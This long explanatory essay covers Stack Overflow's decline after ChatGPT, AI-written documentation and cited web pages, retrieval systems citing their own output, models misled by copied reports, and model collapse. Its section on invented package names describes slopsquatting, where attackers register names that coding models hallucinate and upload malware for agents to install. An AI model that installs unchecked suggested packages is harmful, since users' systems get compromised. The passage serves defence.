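| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

By 24 October, that month's count was 808. The database omits deleted questions, and people have had longer to delete the older ones, so the real fall is probably steeper. The recent figures are also rough. PPC Land counted 1,076 questions for June 2026 when it checked in August, while Cornelißen counted 1,705 for the same month when checking in October. Deletions can't explain why the later count is higher.

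### Why people stopped asking

The monthly count fell by almost half in the nearly nine years between the peak and ChatGPT's release. Since then it has halved about every seven months.

ChatGPT can't have caused the first decline. Many programmers blame strict moderation, because volunteers quickly closed questions they considered unclear or already answered. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, of which 49 per cent met an obstacle such as closure, no response or unexplained negative votes. The site may also have answered so many questions already that people needed to ask new ones less often. Neither explanation accounts well for a sudden fall in 2023, because both had been true for years.

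*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing it with four similar sites. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then. The other two were Stack Overflow's Russian version and Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers. ChatGPT was not officially available to users of either site.

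The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without ChatGPT all five sites would have followed similar trends. Stack Overflow's posts, meaning questions and answers together, fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 in six months, which is a third. If posts on the other sites had fallen by 11 per cent over the same time, the relative fall would be

1 − (0.667 / 0.889) = 0.25

The researchers' own estimate was also about 25 per cent after six months, and 15 per cent averaged over the whole period. They treat 25 per cent as a minimum because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, so the comparison sites may have lost posts to it too.

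Their data end in May 2023, so the estimate covers only the beginning of the collapse. Repeating the comparison for later years would be difficult because AI is now very good at mathematics and China has capable models of its own. The timing still suggests that AI is responsible, since the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

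### Which questions disappeared

The loss would matter little if AI had replaced only easy questions that the site had already answered many times. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) present some evidence for this in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. They had an AI classify 54,600 questions, mostly about Python, posted between two years before ChatGPT's release and three years after. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to under 7 per cent, while advanced ones rose from 15 per cent to 54. Subjects that were common before ChatGPT lost share to rarer ones.

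However, these are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the same percentages held for the whole site, people asked about 16,000 advanced questions a month in late 2022 and only about 2,000 in late 2025, which is still a smaller percentage drop than for easier questions.

The number of new kinds of question may even have grown at first. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Sharma and Li found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent after ChatGPT's release, while questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent. Their data end in 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that beginners and experts both posted less, and that votes on the remaining posts hardly changed.

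### The ban on AI answers

Stack Overflow's moderators banned AI-written posts on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out. They called the ban temporary, but Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still included it on 29 July. The ban covers both questions and answers, including human-written answers reworded by AI.

The main reason was that users could post AI answers, which were often wrong but looked plausible, much faster than volunteers with the right expertise could check them. The site's help pages, quoted in DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, also give the reason that anyone who wants an AI's answer can easily get one elsewhere.

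Enforcing the rule is hard because AI detectors make mistakes. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop relying on them, and many moderators went on strike that summer. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Fengming Liu (2026) looked for signs of AI on 170 other sites in the same network, many of which had announced similar bans. Liu counted 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers. From spring 2023 the words appeared about 14 per cent more often than expected from the earlier trend. Among 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words, the largest rise was 7 per cent.

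The rise in words typical of AI was concentrated on sites where people seldom revised their own answers. On sites where they often did, the words became no more common. Liu can't tell whether people on those sites used AI less or edited out its typical wording, and some people may have picked up the words from AI. So the study doesn't show how many answers AI wrote, but it suggests that a ban alone is weak evidence that a person wrote a recent answer.

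### How answers go out of date

An answer that was right when someone wrote it can become wrong without anyone changing it, for instance because a new version of a library renames a function. Suppose 15 per cent of the valid answers go out of date each year. The share still valid after *t* years is then 0.85 to the power *t*, and after ten years it is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

or about 20 per cent.

While people keep writing, new answers replace the ones that go out of date. If people add 100 correct answers a year, the number of valid answers levels off at about 667, when 100 also go out of date each year. If people then stop writing, about 131 are still valid after ten years.

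The result depends on whether all answers go out of date at the same rate. Suppose half never do, because they explain things like how binary search works, and 30 per cent of the rest go out of date each year. The loss in the first year is the same 15 per cent, but 51 per cent of all the answers are still valid after ten years. A reader therefore needs to know what kind of answer they are reading as well as how old it is.

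An answer's age is an even poorer guide to whether it is obsolete than this suggests. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that 58.4 per cent of the obsolete answers they studied were probably already out of date when posted. Answers about Android phones and Node.js, the program whose tests Bun borrowed, were among the most likely to become obsolete.

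Even when Stack Overflow was busy, users updated only 20.5 per cent of the answers that readers had pointed out were obsolete. Few people write there now, so corrections are probably even rarer, as are comments warning that a method no longer works in a newer version.

A program's writer and its checker may both rely on the same outdated answer. Some of the resulting mistakes, such as calling a function by a name that no longer exists, show up as soon as the program runs, but others don't. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an answer that recommends an outdated security protocol. A program that follows this advice may work and still be open to attack.

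### Tools that arrived too late

Stack Overflow has millions of old answers about Python and Java, but it will probably never have many about a language or library released this year. When OpenAI released an API for its models, programmers asked about it on Stack Overflow, and its tag grew from 0.008 to 0.15 per cent of questions in the data that Han and colleagues collected. A 0.15 per cent share would have meant about 270 questions a month in 2016, but one or two in September 2026.

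Han and colleagues note that language models also do worse on rare programming languages because they are trained on fewer examples. New tools therefore lack human answers where a model's knowledge is most limited. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether models can make up for this by learning from manuals and code alone.

Stack Overflow has started a replacement in which AI does most of the writing. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) describes a shared collection of solutions that coding agents can search and add to. Other agents test each proposed solution, and each agent's reputation is tied to a human user's account. Testing agents can catch many of a solution's errors if they run it, but if they only read it, they may make the same mistake as the agent that wrote it.

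Stack Overflow denies that it is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a senior vice-president says critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". That is fair for existing answers, which people now often get through an AI assistant, but it doesn't address questions that nobody has answered in public.

### What programmers and agents consult instead

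In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83 per cent of respondents looked for answers with a search engine and 70 per cent asked an AI. For specific answers, 72 per cent turned to colleagues, 63 per cent to the code and 60 per cent to the documentation. Some 64 per cent visited Stack Overflow less often for simple questions, but 16 per cent visited it more often to check the sources behind AI answers. People who answer Stack Overflow's survey probably use the site more than other programmers do.

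Answers from colleagues or an AI are mostly private, so the next person with the same problem can't find them. Public discussion doesn't seem to have simply moved elsewhere. *Coding Alone?* followed individual developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found that how much work they produce has become less closely tied to how much they take part in public reviews and comments.

Official manuals are public, but AI helps to write many of them. In a 2026 survey reported by The Content Wrangler, 78 per cent of technical writers said they used AI, either in regular production or in trials. In another survey, summarised by Dr.Explain, a company that sells documentation software, 76 per cent used AI regularly. Of the respondents to that survey, 44 per cent spent less time drafting because of AI, while 43 per cent spent more time checking facts. The extra checking is reassuring if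 the writers check against the program or ask the people who built it.

These surveys count writers, so they don't show what share of manuals AI wrote. Open admissions of AI use are almost no help. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found them in only 156 of more than 250,000 projects, counting code comments and change messages as well as documentation. Like the marks that coding agents leave on commits, these admissions give only a lower bound on AI use.

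AI systems also make up a growing share of the manuals' readers. GitBook (2026), which hosts documentation for other companies, reports that AI made under 10 per cent of visits in January 2025, about 41 per cent that December, and more than half by May 2026. An error in an AI-written manual can therefore end up in a program without any person having read the faulty sentence.

### The program as its own reference

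The obvious reply is that programmers have always needed the software more than answers about it. A library's source code shows exactly what each function does in the version at hand, and so does running it. Neither can be out of date for that version. An agent can call a function to find out whether it rounds 2.5 up or down in less time than a search would take, then save the trial as a test. As Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) points out, a test checks the same thing every time.

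Running the code is a very good way to answer questions about what a function does, even for new tools that have no human answers. It helps less with finding out which behaviour programmers can rely on. In Python 3.6, dictionaries, which store pairs such as a product and its price, kept their entries in the order a program had added them. Python's developers told people not to rely on this order, and guaranteed it only in version 3.7. A test in version 3.6 would have shown the order, but not whether it was guaranteed.

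Old answers also record faults that are hard to reproduce, such as one that appears only on one kind of computer or after a week of heavy use. Some questions are about the world outside the program, such as what tax law requires for clothing.

### Keeping dated copies

For knowledge that a program can't supply, people can at least preserve what others wrote before AI text became common. People usually compare this writing to low-background steel. Steel made after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 picked up traces of radioactive material from the air, so builders of sensitive radiation detectors sought out older steel, some of it from sunken warships. Similarly, a copy of a website from before ChatGPT's release contains almost no AI text.

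Unlike old steel, archived answers can be copied as often as anyone likes, but they also go out of date. If 15 per cent of the valid answers expire each year, an archive in which every answer was right in late 2022 would be about 52 per cent valid now. Such an archive keeps its full value only for people who still use the software of that time, as many banks and factories do.

The date on a page doesn't reliably show how old its text is, because people can edit old text. After Stack Overflow agreed in 2024 to supply its content to OpenAI, some users replaced their own highly rated answers with protest messages, and one reported being suspended for it, according to ITPro. Revision histories show when such edits were made. On the sites Liu studied, only 1.7 per cent of the edited answers from 2021 and 2022 were first edited after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than one answer in 150 changed length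 between the September 2023 and April 2024 copies of the archive, though both copies predate the protest.

Software Heritage, which the French research institute Inria started in 2016, archives public source code and its history of changes. A programmer can put any date on a commit, but the archive also records when it copied the code. It gives each file an identifier calculated from the file's contents, so a reader can tell if even one character has changed.

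Such archives are becoming harder to access. Stack Overflow's posts carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy them if they credit the writers and share the result on the same terms. Until 2024 the company placed full copies on the Internet Archive. It now asks people to log in and agree not to train language models on the files. Reddit, another large source of people's advice, has blocked the Internet Archive from copying most of its pages since 2025. These limits target AI companies but also make it harder for others to keep a copy.

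### Labels under European law

For text written from now on, a label could do some of the work that dates do for older text. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required labels since 2 August 2026, and national authorities can enforce it, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It contains two separate duties that concern text:

- **Companies that supply AI systems** must mark generated text in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market before 2 August have longer to comply, according to Sidley, another law firm. The duty doesn't cover AI that only helps with standard editing.
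- **Organisations that publish AI-written text** to inform people about matters of public interest must say that AI wrote it. They need not do so if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray. In June the European Commission finished a code of practice that companies can sign and follow to show they comply. Text published before the rules took effect needs no label, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

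Readers of software manuals will probably see few labels as a result. The manual for a programming library is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest, and a company can publish an AI-written article on clothing tax without a label if a person has reviewed it. The machine-readable mark covers more text, but it may be lost when somebody copies the text into another file or rewrites it.

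## When AI search tools cite pages written by AI

Many programmers who used to ask questions on Stack Overflow now ask an AI assistant that searches the web. The assistant picks a few pages, writes an answer from them and cites them. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a model answer questions about events after its training. It also gives readers something to check the answer against, but a cited page is a weak check if AI wrote it from the same sources as the answer.

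### Who wrote the cited pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from records of what people had asked AI search tools and a climate chatbot. A program typed each question into the tools' ordinary websites and collected the 26,266 pages they cited. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 pages, and the commercial detector Pangram classified 3,056 of those, or 16 per cent, as AI-written.

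Copilot had the highest share of AI-written sources, at 27.8 per cent, followed by Gemini at 14.7, Perplexity at 9.4 and ChatGPT at 7.3. These shares are rougher than the overall figure because their totals include pages the researchers couldn't read. Copilot's share is also nearer 26.9 per cent when calculated from the paper's own counts.

Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts that the researchers had recent models write. It did worse on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had accused of publishing AI text, where it missed 33. If it also missed 31.4 per cent of the AI text among the cited pages, and flagged no human text, the true share would be

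0.16 / (1 − 0.314) ≈ 0.23

or about 23 per cent.

A page written by AI is not necessarily wrong, as Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge, and they did not check the cited pages for errors. Some of the flagged pages were papers on PubMed Central, the American government's archive of medical papers, and the scientists who wrote them may have used AI only to improve their English. Another 28 came from factually.co, which calls itself an AI-powered research tool and warns on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard." But when the researchers looked through 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that AI had helped to write them, they found none.

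The audit's figure of 16 per cent falls between the two estimates of AI's share of all English web pages, 10 per cent and about a third, so the audit also doesn't show that search tools prefer AI text.

The share of cited pages containing AI text depends heavily on the question. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found AI text in 38.9 per cent of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent in June. Most of their questions asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in a city, and companies have a strong reason to publish pages that answer such questions. The January figure was 20.6 per cent for more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Druck and Smith also used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted pages that mixed human and AI text.

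### A model that reads its own answers

Druck and Smith wanted to know what happens when a model retrieves pages that it wrote itself. Their simulations repeated three steps:

1. The model reads a question and a set of web pages, usually between five and ten, and writes ten separate answers.
2. The model expands one or more of the answers into articles, under instructions not to change what the answer says.
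3. The articles join or replace the web pages, and the model answers the question again.

The simulation used three versions of the last step. In "Replace All", new articles replaced every page in every round. In "Replace One", one new article replaced one original page per round, so no originals were left by the tenth round. In "Search", the most realistic version, the original pages stayed, each round added one article, and search software chose the ten most relevant passages for the model to read.

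Druck and Smith counted a comparison question as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same things. They counted any other question as collapsed if another model judged every pair of answers in a sample to be paraphrases. The table shows how many questions had collapsed in the first round, before GPT-5.2 Chat had read any of its own articles, and in the last round. GPT-5.2 Chat was the version that ChatGPT used at the time.

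| Version | Comparison questions, first round | Last round | Other questions, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Across all the experiments, including those with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6 per cent) ended in collapse. About 8 per cent had met the definition of collapse from the start. As a control, Druck and Smith ran the process without adding the model's articles, and the answers kept their normal variety.

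When an article replaced a single original page, 23 per cent of the comparison questions collapsed, compared with 29 per cent when articles replaced every page.

Chance partly determines which answers survive. When Druck and Smith asked GPT-5.2 for the best streamers on Twitch, a video site, it first gave ten different lists, half of which included the streamer xQc. After five rounds, xQc was on every list, and Ninja, another streamer who had often appeared, was on none. Nine separate runs of the same question ended with different streamers. Even items named in all ten initial answers disappeared completely about 7 to 10 per cent of the time.

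The model's own articles had so much influence because it cited them far more often. In the second round of Replace One, it cited 38.9 per cent of its own articles, 9.4 per cent of the AI-written pages from the web and 7.4 per cent of the human-written ones. Its articles answered the question more directly than most web pages, but even among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, Druck and Smith found that the model cited 38.2 per cent of its own and 13.3 per cent of the others.

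Druck and Smith suspect that the model prefers its own work, as other researchers have found when models grade text. A simpler explanation is that the model had written the article after reading almost the same set of pages, so the article contained what it would have concluded from the remaining pages anyway. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Giving one model articles written by another would help, and Druck and Smith plan to try this.

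Both researchers work for Graphite, which sells search marketing and so benefits if companies worry about their place in AI answers. The design also favours collapse in some ways. The model's articles were the only new material during the simulations, whereas on the real web people keep reviewing restaurants. In two of the three versions, the model always received its own articles, whether or not a search would have found them.

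Druck and Smith used questions with no single right answer and left out factual ones because answers to those ought to agree. That makes the result hard to apply to software, where a programmer often wants the one correct answer. Suppose a model misreads the Massachusetts clothing rule in three answers out of ten, and somebody publishes one of those three as an article. The model might then cite the article and give the wrong rule every time. If somebody published one of the other seven instead, it might always give the right rule, and the loss of variety would do no harm.

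Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested factual accuracy. They took 1,000 search queries with known answers, collected ten web pages for each, and added AI-written articles one at a time until these made up two-thirds of the pages. About 81 per cent of the top ten results from a standard keyword search were then AI-written, but the accuracy of the final answers fell only slightly, from 68.2 to 67.7 per cent. When an AI model ranked the pages instead, accuracy rose slightly, from 68.4 to 70.2 per cent.

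Each AI article in this test combined several of the original pages, and 67 per cent of the AI articles contained the correct answer, compared with 52 per cent of the originals. When Yu and colleagues instead added articles with deliberately altered names and numbers, the keyword search ranked some of them in the top ten and accuracy fell to 65.6 per cent, while the AI ranking left almost all of them out.

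### Five sources or five copies

The twenty good articles in Yu and colleagues' test contained no information that wasn't in the ten original pages. A reader who found the same claim in all twenty might still take that as strong support. How much support it really gives depends on whether the articles are independent, and a standard rule of probability shows how large the difference is:

odds after a report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

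Suppose the odds that a surprising claim is true are 1 to 100, and that each source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. One report then raises the odds to 4 to 100. Five independent reports multiply them by

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

which makes the odds about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91 per cent.

Now suppose that one source made the claim and four others copied it. The copies would exist whether the claim was true or false, so each multiplies the odds by 1. The total is

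4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4

and the probability is still under 4 per cent. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports will be confident of a claim that is almost certainly false. A copy adds something only if its publisher checked the claim and would have dropped it if the check had failed.

Newspapers copied one another long before AI. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of these were agency stories or articles shared by papers with the same owner.

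They then tested whether AI models make the same mistake as the reader. They showed four models false claims about invented people, backed by either one report or three identical reports from different invented outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6 per cent of the claims with one report and 71 per cent with three. Phi4, a somewhat larger model from Microsoft, accepted 21 per cent with one and 90 per cent with three. Telling these two models that all three reports were reprints of one agency story made no significant difference.

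Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, though it accepted 64 per cent of the claims based on a single report. Adding two copies didn't significantly change that. When told that the reports were reprints, it accepted none. All four models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may handle copies better.

Software can remove the copies before a model sees them. When Metales and colleagues kept only one report from each group of copies, phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from around 60 per cent to 9. Their text comparison recognised copies by shared wording, so it caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions that three AI models had reworded. A second test, which looked for names that weren't in the earlier report, caught most of the reworded versions but only 17 per cent of the cases in which journalists had reworked the same source.

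### Circular citation

Copying becomes harder to notice when the original later cites the copy. In 2008 an American student jokingly added to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia's article eventually cited one of them as evidence for the name. Anyone who followed the citation found a real newspaper that used it. Only the article's edit history showed that the joke came first.

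Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, could make such loops more common. The company's model, Grok, writes and edits the articles, many of which started as copies of Wikipedia's. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia had more than 6 million articles by August 2026. They cite a count by Ahrefs, a company that analyses web searches, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI tools and Copilot, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia.

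DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia stopped updating its articles on 24 April without announcing it. Readers could still send in corrections, but Grokipedia didn't act on them. SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June, and in August Grokipedia's article on the company still didn't mention it. Chatbots that cited Grokipedia in those months were relying on text that nobody was correcting.

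*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that Grokipedia's updates resumed in late September. Adair, a journalism professor, had found two Grokipedia articles under his name. One credited him with 19 years in minor league baseball because Grok had merged him with Bill Adair, a player who died in 2002. The other was about the right man but contained 32 errors, under a label saying Grok had fact-checked it. Wikipedia's much shorter article about him had no errors. Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia, because AI is good at finding details in obscure corners of the web.

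A Grokipedia citation may not support the sentence it follows. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that Adair founded, looked at the article on the Canadian singer Feist. Grok had copied the article from Wikipedia and added that her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 list of the best Canadian indie rock songs. If a chatbot repeated the claim and cited Grokipedia, a reader would have to follow one more citation to reach that list.

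The counts show that chatbots cite Grokipedia, but not how often they repeat its mistakes. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026), a summary labeled as AI-written in a public database of AI incidents, blames these citations for spreading misinformation.

### Invented package names

AI coding tools can refer to software libraries that don't exist. Most programs depend on libraries, which programmers install as named packages from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the installation fails and the mistake is obvious. But anyone can register an unused name and upload malicious code under it, and the next person or agent to follow the model's advice will install that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

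Spracklen and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of how often models name software packages that do not exist, using 16 models and 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open-source models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on the same programming questions. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they named did not exist, and the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the rest.

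The rate can be much higher on questions designed to prompt the mistake. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a programmer's own computer and found rates of 0 to 10 per cent on routine tasks and 40 to 73 per cent on such questions.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names. More than half of these differ from a real name by a single character. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of them from tutorials that call a package by an informal name. Asking a second model whether such a package exists could therefore produce the same wrong answer.

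Looking up the package name in the registry is a far better check, and a coding agent can do it in a moment, but the lookup has to be current. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used package lists from 2025, so they counted some newer packages as invented. They made the same mistake with correct code in which a package's name differs from the name that programs use for it. Fixing these and smaller errors lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

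Even a current registry shows only that somebody has registered the name. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Others may have been harmless, since researchers also register such names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages the registries had already removed.

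Once somebody registers an invented package name, the lookup makes the model's mistake look correct. Raj and Sahu therefore add a second check, a classifier that uses the package's name and registry record to estimate whether the package is suspicious. Registries can also refuse to register invented names. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of the names that all five models invent, PyPI's rules already blocked more than half of the Python names, leaving 41 that anyone could still register.

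## What happens to models trained on the output of other models

A search tool that cites its own articles may give less varied answers, but its underlying model stays the same. Training a new model on such articles can affect every program, test and manual the model writes. As Visokay and colleagues point out, the public web is the largest source of training text for language models, and about a quarter of its pages now contain AI writing.

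*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) popularized the fear that training on the output of other models will ruin later models. It describes model collapse in two stages. Early on, models lose information about rare cases in the original data. Later, their output has little in common with that data and often varies much less.

### Nine generations of a language model

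Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The experiment went as follows:

1. Train the model further on the articles.
2. Show it a passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and have it write the next 64. Repeat this for the whole collection, which produces an artificial collection of the same size.
3. Train the next model on the artificial collection instead of the articles, then go back to step 2.

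Each generation was tested on real articles and scored by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m scored 115 before it was trained on real articles and 34 afterward. In later generations, which were not trained on real articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. These models predicted the test articles clearly worse than the first generation did, but still much better than the original OPT-125m.

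The decline is easier to see in the models' writing. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled remarks on architecture. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

In another version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the real data, and perplexity rose only slightly. The severe decline occurred in the version where each model lost all access to the original articles.

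Some of the lost variety may come from how the models generated text. They used beam search, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the most likely. This favours common wording from the first round on.

### Why rare things disappear first

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error: a limited sample leaves out some of the data, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. The sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse.

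Druck and Smith illustrate this with a fair die that is rolled ten times and then reweighted to match the results. If you never rolled a 2, the new die can't produce one, and neither can any die based on its rolls. The chance of missing the 2 is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent, and the chance of missing at least one of the six numbers is about 73 per cent.

The same thing happens to rare words. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, studied a very simple model that learns only how often each word occurs. Each new model learns from a text that the previous one produced. If a word occurs λ times in the original text, the chance that it is still in use after k rounds is at least

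1 − e^(−λ/k)

A word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive ten rounds, and one that occurred ten times has at least a 63 per cent chance. For a word that occurred only once, the formula gives a minimum chance of only about 10 per cent. Such a word has a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first round.

### How fast variety shrinks

Measurements that vary around an average, such as people's heights, often follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The curve has a mean, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how widely the values spread. Suppose a model draws M samples from such a curve, fits a new curve to them, draws M samples from the new curve, and so on.

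The usual way to fit the curve, called maximum likelihood, sets the new mean to the samples' average, x̄, and the new variance to their average squared distance from x̄. This makes the variance slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean:

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + M(x̄ − μ)²

The left side is Mσ² on average. The last term is σ² on average, because the average of M samples has a variance of σ²/M. That leaves (M − 1)σ² for the middle term. Dividing by M gives the expected variance of the new curve:

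expected new variance = σ² × (M − 1)/M

The same factor applies in every round, so after n rounds the expected variance is

σ² × ((M − 1)/M)ⁿ

With 100 samples per round (M = 100), each round removes 1 per cent of the remaining expected variance, so about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 rounds. With a million samples per round, 99.99 per cent would be left after 100 rounds.

Most runs lose more variance than this, but the average is higher because the variance happens to grow in a few runs. A typical run with M = 100 keeps only about 13 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds.

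Dividing by M − 1 instead of M, as statisticians often do, keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. A typical run has only about 36 per cent of its original variance after 100 rounds, and Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance eventually goes to zero. They find that the number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so collapse could be very slow with large datasets.

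### Keeping the old data

In all these examples, each model learns only from the previous one's output. In practice, older data usually stays on the web when someone trains a new model, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the old data with adding to it.

Their mathematical example is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². Each later round adds T examples with answers from the latest model plus new noise. If the new examples replace the old ones, the error after n rounds is

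error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

If the examples accumulate, it is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are, because the examples from round i make up only 1/i of the data when they arrive. Their noise moves the model only 1/i as far and so adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

With 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the first part of both formulas is 10/100, or 0.1. After ten rounds, the error is 1.0 if new data replaces the old and about 0.155 if the data accumulates.

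Accumulation also means that later models train on more data, which could explain part of the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third case, in which the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's:

| What the next model trains on | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
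|---|---|---|---|
| Only new output, same amount each round | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| Only new output, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 | No limit |
| The original data and all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

More data slows the growth in error, but only keeping the old data stops it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same with small language models trained from scratch on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier training data, the models got worse each round, and after eight rounds one wrote nonsense words such as "possibilitant". When the output was added to the earlier data, the models did as well as the first one or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping a fixed starting collection protected the later models even though humans hadn't written it.

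The protection was weaker for images. In models that generate faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

The web is probably somewhere between the two cases. Most old pages remain, but people delete or rewrite some of them, and AI's share of existing pages is growing faster than before. Developers can keep their own copies of older text, but these gradually go out of date.

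### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is partly because they mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern a model's average error on real data, which may rise at all, rise disastrously or grow without limit. Another four concern what the model produces:

- Its output loses almost all variety.
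- Rare cases disappear.
- Whole categories disappear or blend together.
- Things appear that the real data would never contain.

The eighth definition is a change in how much a model improves with more data.

The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not another. In an earlier experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse because it had stopped rising.

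Schaeffer and colleagues think error is unlikely to rise disastrously or without limit in large models, because developers keep old data and get better at filtering. They calculate that in the simplest mathematical model of collapse, the number of model generations before all variety disappears is proportional to the size of the dataset. For a dataset as large as the public web, that would be trillions of generations. Schaeffer also helped write the Gerstgrasser paper, so the two papers aren't independent assessments.

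But the calculation concerns total collapse, and rare words can disappear in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that models will probably lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly. This is the kind of loss that matters most for software. Common functions appear in many programs, but a warning about a fault on one type of computer may appear on a single page. A model that has lost such details may still write good everyday code but fail to produce the unusual input that would expose a bug.

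### Filtering by a verifier

Developers usually discard some of a model's output before training on the rest, using a person, a program or another model as the verifier.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses an experiment with a small model to show why checking generated answers can help. The model had to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers derived from a grid of numbers. Its single best guess was right about 20 per cent of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was right about 60 per cent of the time, but the model was no better at picking out the right one. A verifier that could recognise the right candidate would therefore add information that the model lacked.

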